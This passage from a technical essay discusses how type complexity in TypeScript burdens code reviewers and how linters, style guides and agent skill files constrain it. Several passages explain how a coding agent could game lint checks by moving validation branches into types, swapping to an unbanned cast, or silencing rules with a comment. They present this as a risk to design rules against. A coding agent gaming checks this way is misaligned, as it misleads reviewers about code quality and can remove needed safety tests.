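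TypeScript also falls short of Lean in two ways that force the reviewer to read the code. First, a Lean proof can't quietly skip a step. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists every assumption that the main theorems rely on, and these are only Lean's three standard axioms. TypeScript produces no such list, so a reviewer has to look for assertions and `any` in the body. Second, any valid proof of a theorem will do, but a function can have the right type and still be wrong. `setUserName` could convert the name to capitals and still have its declared type. A legible type leaves the reviewer less to check in the body, but the reviewer usually still has to read it.

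### Signs that a type has gone too far

A type that is longer than the code it guards is a bad sign. In Lean, a reviewer can read a few lines of type instead of millions of lines of code. But `ValueAt` uses five lines of type-level recursion to guard a loop that splits a path and sets one field, and a reviewer could have checked the loop directly in less time. A long type may still be worthwhile if the code has many callers, since it also guards every call.

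A single use site is perhaps the clearest sign that a stronger type no longer helps the reviewer, because anyone can check for it by searching the project, without judging how difficult the type is. The main exception is a type that prevents a very serious error at its one use site, though even there a plain type that everyone understands would usually be safer.

Another sign is that nobody can predict the type's result on a small input. A reviewer can test this by writing down what they expect `Paths<{ tags: string[] }>` to produce, then checking in an editor. If the type's author gets it wrong too, people are relying on the name `Paths` and not on the definition. If a coding agent wrote the type, the reviewer can ask it to predict the result before it runs the compiler. A wrong prediction suggests that the model wrote the type without fully working out what it does.

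A stronger type also stops helping when a reviewer can't judge a change to it without running the compiler. Removing the square brackets from `[T] extends [object]` deletes only four characters but can change the result for every optional field in a project. In a web diff, the edit looks like tidying. An exact type-level test in the same pull request would make the change reviewable if it covered an optional field, because the test's expected result would also have to change and the reviewer would see that in the diff.

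## Rules that limit type complexity

A reviewer who sends back an elaborate type may have to repeat the argument on the next pull request, and coding agents can produce many of them. A team can avoid this by agreeing on a rule in advance. Some teams restrict which language features they use, as Snoyman proposed for Haskell. Others rely on written advice, instructions for agents, or a linter, a program that reports code patterns the team wants to avoid.

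### Google's advice on type operators

In its TypeScript style guide, Google grants that mapped and conditional types, including standard ones such as `Partial` and `Pick`, are succinct and powerful, but objects that they "require the reader to mentally evaluate the type expression", which is harder still when the expression depends on types in other files. How TypeScript evaluates them is also underspecified and often changes between compiler versions, so code can compile by accident. Google adds that an editor's search for uses of a field doesn't find those in a `Pick` type, so a programmer who renames the field can miss them.

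Google's main alternative is to write the fields out and let one record extend another. Applied to the `User` record, it looks like this:

```ts
// computed
type Contact = Pick<User, "name" | "email">;

// written out
interface Contact { name: string; email?: string }
interface User extends Contact { id: number }
```

The second version has no duplicate fields either, because `User` gets its name and email from `Contact`. It also shows that the email is optional, which a reader of the first version has to look up.

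This alternative can't replace `Paths`, because extending one record from another doesn't produce a list of paths. But Google also advises more generally that a little repetition is often much less of a burden in the long run than a complex type. For an order with three paths, following that advice means writing the union by hand.

The guide still allows mapped and conditional types, subject to these considerations. But it also includes the instruction to "always use the simplest type construct that can possibly express your code", and its conventions make instructions in that form mandatory. A reviewer could reject `ValueAt` on that basis if a plain function would do.

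However, the rule works only if someone notices the type. The programmers in the eye-tracking study barely looked at ordinary annotations, and a reviewer who skims an elaborate type the same way won't think to apply the guide. An automatic check avoids this problem, but it needs a definition of "too complex" that a program can test.

### How Clippy scores a type

Clippy, the standard linter for Rust, has a rule called `type_complexity` that gives each type a score. In an early version of Clippy, every named type, tuple or array adds 10 points times its nesting level, and a function type adds 50 times its level. References add only one point each. A comment on GitHub from 2020 quotes the same weights for named types, tuples and references. The type `Vec<Vec<Box<(u32, u32, u32, u32)>>>`, a list of lists of boxed groups of four numbers, scores 300:

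```
Vec              10 × 1       =  10
  Vec            10 × 2       =  20
    Box          10 × 3       =  30
      (...)      10 × 4       =  40
        u32      10 × 5 × 4   = 200
```

The default limit is 250, according to Klocwork's copy of the rule's documentation, so Clippy reports this type. The message includes advice to move parts of the type into separate `type` definitions.

Following that advice satisfies the rule immediately. In Rust's own tests for the rule, Clippy reports the type above in a record field, a function argument and a return value, but not in a definition such as `type Alias = ...`. A field that uses the alias scores 10. The advice is reasonable for a type like this one, because a good name helps and the definition only lists parts. With an elaborate type, though, the name hides the difficulty. Under Clippy's scoring, `Paths<Order>` would score 30 wherever a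 function used it, and its definition would not be scored.

The early version also ignores the conditions a function puts on its type parameters. Libraries such as Bevy do much of their type-level work in those conditions, so the rule could pass a function whose trait errors take experienced programmers ten minutes to trace.

Rust programmers disagree about where the limit should be. Linebender, which develops the Xilem user-interface library, raised it to 400 because 250 produced warnings for "rather simple types", and describes the new number as a guess. Sterz (2025), in *rest-server/router*, silenced the rule in code from Proxmox, arguing that new names would bring little benefit because the types were in private code and an example. A coding agent can also silence the rule with one line. In the documentation of another rule, which scores functions, Clippy's developers warn users not to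 treat it as a measure of how hard code is to understand.

### What complexity limits leave out

Many projects already limit the complexity of functions, but the *complexity* rule in ESLint, the most widely used JavaScript linter, doesn't count conditional types. The rule counts the independent paths through a function. The count starts at 1 and goes up by one for each branch or loop, and by default the rule reports an error when it exceeds 20. The rule's source code, by Patrick Brosset, lists everything that adds to the count, including `if`, loops, `&&`, `||` and the `? :` expression. A conditional type also uses `?` and `:`, but the parser labels it as a different construct, which isn't on the list. The type `Paths` therefore gets no score, although the earlier function `paths`, which has the same logic, scores 5.

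SonarSource's *Metric definitions* has a similar list for the code-quality tool SonarQube, which doesn't mention types. SonarSource's other measure, cognitive complexity, estimates how hard it is to follow a function's control flow (the order in which its statements run). Types have no statements, so this measure very probably doesn't count them either. Biome's *noExcessiveCognitiveComplexity*, a rule in another linter, uses the same method and scores only functions.

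An agent that has to stay under such a limit can therefore move branches into types without affecting the score. This function looks up a value in an order:

```ts
function lookup(order: Order, path: string) {
  let target: any = order;
  for (const key of path.split(".")) {
    if (typeof target !== "object" || target === null || !(key in target)) {
      throw new Error("no such path: " + path);
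    }
    target = target[key];
  }
  return target;
}
```

ESLint gives the function a score of 5: one to start with, plus one each for the loop, the `if` and the two `||` operators. If the agent declares the argument as `path: Paths<Order>` and deletes the `if` test, the score falls to 2. The reviewer now has to read a recursive type as well as the simpler function, but the report shows only the lower score.

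That can be a good trade if the function has many callers, because the checker rejects a wrong path before the program runs. But if paths arrive from a web form, it is a bad trade, because the deleted test was the only protection. The loophole is also fairly narrow, because types can replace only tests of whether an argument is valid. TypeScript deletes types before the program runs, so any branch that decides what the program does has to stay in the function. Agents may rarely have a reason to use the loophole, since most functions are far below 20.

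Tools can be written to count branches in types. The npm trends documentation for the package cognitive-complexity-ts lists scoring types as one of its deliberate departures from SonarSource's method. Conditional and mapped types add to the score, and add more when nested. This would correctly give `Paths` a higher score than `Flags`, and a team could use the score to find the few types worth reviewing carefully.

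### Bans on escape hatches

Linters more often restrict the opposite fault. A rule called `no-explicit-any`, from the typescript-eslint project, reports each `any` that a programmer writes. It would report the shortest repair of `setField`, but not a close relative:

```ts
(order as any)[key] = value;                       // reported
(order as Record<string, unknown>)[key] = value;   // not reported
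```

The second line treats the order as a record that can have any field, so the call `setField(order, "idd", "seven")` still compiles. If a rule bans only `any`, an agent can therefore still use a cast that is just as short and unsafe. If agents take the easiest route, such a ban should lead to other casts more often than to elaborate types.

Pressure towards elaborate types starts when a team also forbids assertions and suppression comments. `ValueAt` then becomes the easiest repair to submit for the forty calls with dotted paths, although it is the hardest to read, and without a limit on type complexity, no rule discourages it. This is an inference from incentives rather than a measured result, and Wynter's experiment on deleted files gives a reason to doubt it.

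A complete ban also prohibits some useful code. The wrapper `logged` needs `any` in its bound to preserve the types of the function it wraps, and `no-explicit-any` reports this use along with careless ones.

Google takes a milder approach to `any`. It asks programmers to consider a more specific type first, then `unknown`, which accepts any value but doesn't let code use it without checking its type. If `any` is still the right choice, they can suppress the linter's warning and write down why. Google's example is a test that needs only part of a book service and casts a small fake to the full type.

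A rule that allows casts with a stated reason lets an agent use one openly instead of writing a complex type to avoid it. A reviewer can judge a reason such as "only this test uses the fake" much faster than a recursive type that avoids the cast. Pohle's agents worked under a similar rule, and most of their suppressions were necessary. But a model can write a plausible reason for almost any cast, so the rule works only if someone reads the reasons.

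Google is stricter about comments that silence the type checker. It forbids `@ts-ignore` and discourages `@ts-expect-error` even in tests, because the comment hides every error on the line, not just the expected one. This is why the test with the misspelt `Pahts` passed. Type-level tests that specify the expected result don't have this problem.

### Instructions for agents

Developers also give agents skills, which are instruction files that an agent loads when they seem relevant to a task. Two published skills differ in their advice on types.

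Cursor's *deslop* skill (2026) tells an agent to compare its branch with the main branch and remove "AI-generated slop", including needless comments, unusual defensive checks and "casts to any used only to bypass type issues". The skill has 11,700 installations, according to one skills directory, and Cursor says it is part of its own developers' workflows.

The instructions don't specify what should replace a cast. They call for minimal edits and unchanged behaviour, which favours a repair like `ValueAt` that leaves the callers alone. Their advice on deeply nested code is to return early, which a type can't do. The last item, on patterns that don't match the surrounding code, is the most likely to apply to an elaborate type. It would be a good reason to remove `ValueAt` from a project of plain records, but a reason to keep it in a project that already has twenty such types.

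The other skill, *TypeScript Advanced Types*, teaches agents to write elaborate types. wshobson recommends it for "ensuring compile-time type safety in TypeScript projects", a description that fits nearly any TypeScript task. The examples include conditional types nested five deep and a recursive `Path` type much like `Paths`. `Path` has no special case for arrays, and the record used to demonstrate it doesn't contain an array, so an agent that copies the type gets no warning about a field like `tags`.

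The skill advises agents to use simple types when possible and avoid deep nesting, but it lists this advice under performance. It warns that overly complex types slow compilation and doesn't mention their effect on readers. The directory page that hosts the skill has a summary with better advice, which is to reserve heavy conditional and mapped types for public interfaces. That sentence appears to be the directory's own, in which case an agent that loads the skill never sees it.

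Some of the examples would also make poor models for generated code. One describes a client for a web service whose argument list nests one conditional type inside another. It doesn't compile as written, because the client requires every address to define all four kinds of request and the sample address "/users" defines only two. The skill recommends tests for types, but its simple equality test can give the wrong result for `any`.

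The two skills conflict if an agent loads both. In wshobson's example of an object built step by step, one method ends with `return this as any` because the type checker can't confirm that the object matches the method's elaborate return type. Cursor's instructions tell the agent to remove that kind of cast. The agent would then have to find an even more complicated type or, preferably, give up the first one, and neither skill specifies which to choose.

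The two skills and Google's section on mapped and conditional types include no measurements of their effect on the code that agents write. These rules rest on their authors' judgement, much like the Haskell programmers' testimony.

### A rule set for casts and types together

A team can limit casts and elaborate types at the same time, with a way out of each. These settings for ESLint and two of its plugins do so:

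```js
rules: {
  // escape hatches
  "@typescript-eslint/no-explicit-any": "error",
  "@typescript-eslint/no-non-null-assertion": "error",
  "@typescript-eslint/consistent-type-assertions":
    ["error", { assertionStyle: "never" }],
  "@typescript-eslint/ban-ts-comment": "error",

  // new type-level programs
  "no-restricted-syntax": ["error", "TSConditionalType", "TSMappedType"],

  // every exception needs a reason
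  "@eslint-community/eslint-comments/require-description": "error"
}
```

ESLint's `no-restricted-syntax` rule reports any syntax the team lists, in this case conditional and mapped types. It reports these types only where they are defined, so uses of existing ones, such as `Partial<User>` and `ReturnType<typeof setTimeout>`, pass. Splitting a type into several aliases can avoid Clippy's complexity warning, but it doesn't avoid this rule, because ESLint reports every conditional or mapped type wherever it is written.

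Applied to the four repairs of `setField`, the rules separate them fairly well. The modest generic and the plain function pass. The cast produces an error, and so does the version with `Record`. The recursive path type produces five errors: three for the conditionals in `ValueAt`, and one each for the `any` and the exclamation mark in its loop. An agent that still thinks the path type is worth having must explain itself where the reviewer will see it:

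```ts
// eslint-disable-next-line no-restricted-syntax -- 40 calls pass dotted paths
```

The reviewer can check that claim by searching the project, without evaluating the type.

The rules report harmless types such as `Flags`, and the function that turns plain text into a `CustomerId` needs an exception for its one assertion. A library whose purpose is to compute types would need so many exceptions that it should turn off `no-restricted-syntax` and rely on type-level tests. The rules also miss some type-level logic. A type can branch by looking up a field, as the prime-number program did before conditional types existed. The linter doesn't check installed packages either, so an agent could import `Paths` from type-fest, although a reviewer might prefer that to a new, untested copy.

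An agent could also turn a rule off for a whole file with a single comment. A few lines in its instructions can forbid this and tell it what to do when it gets stuck:

```
- Clear type errors with the simplest type that works. Some repetition is fine.
- Before adding a conditional or mapped type, count the calls that need it.
- If a cast is clearer than the type that would replace it, keep the cast
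  and give the reason on the line above.
- Never turn off a lint rule for a whole file.
```

The third line matters most for readability because it allows a cast if the code explains it. Without that line, an agent that treats every cast as a fault has no reason to stop adding types.
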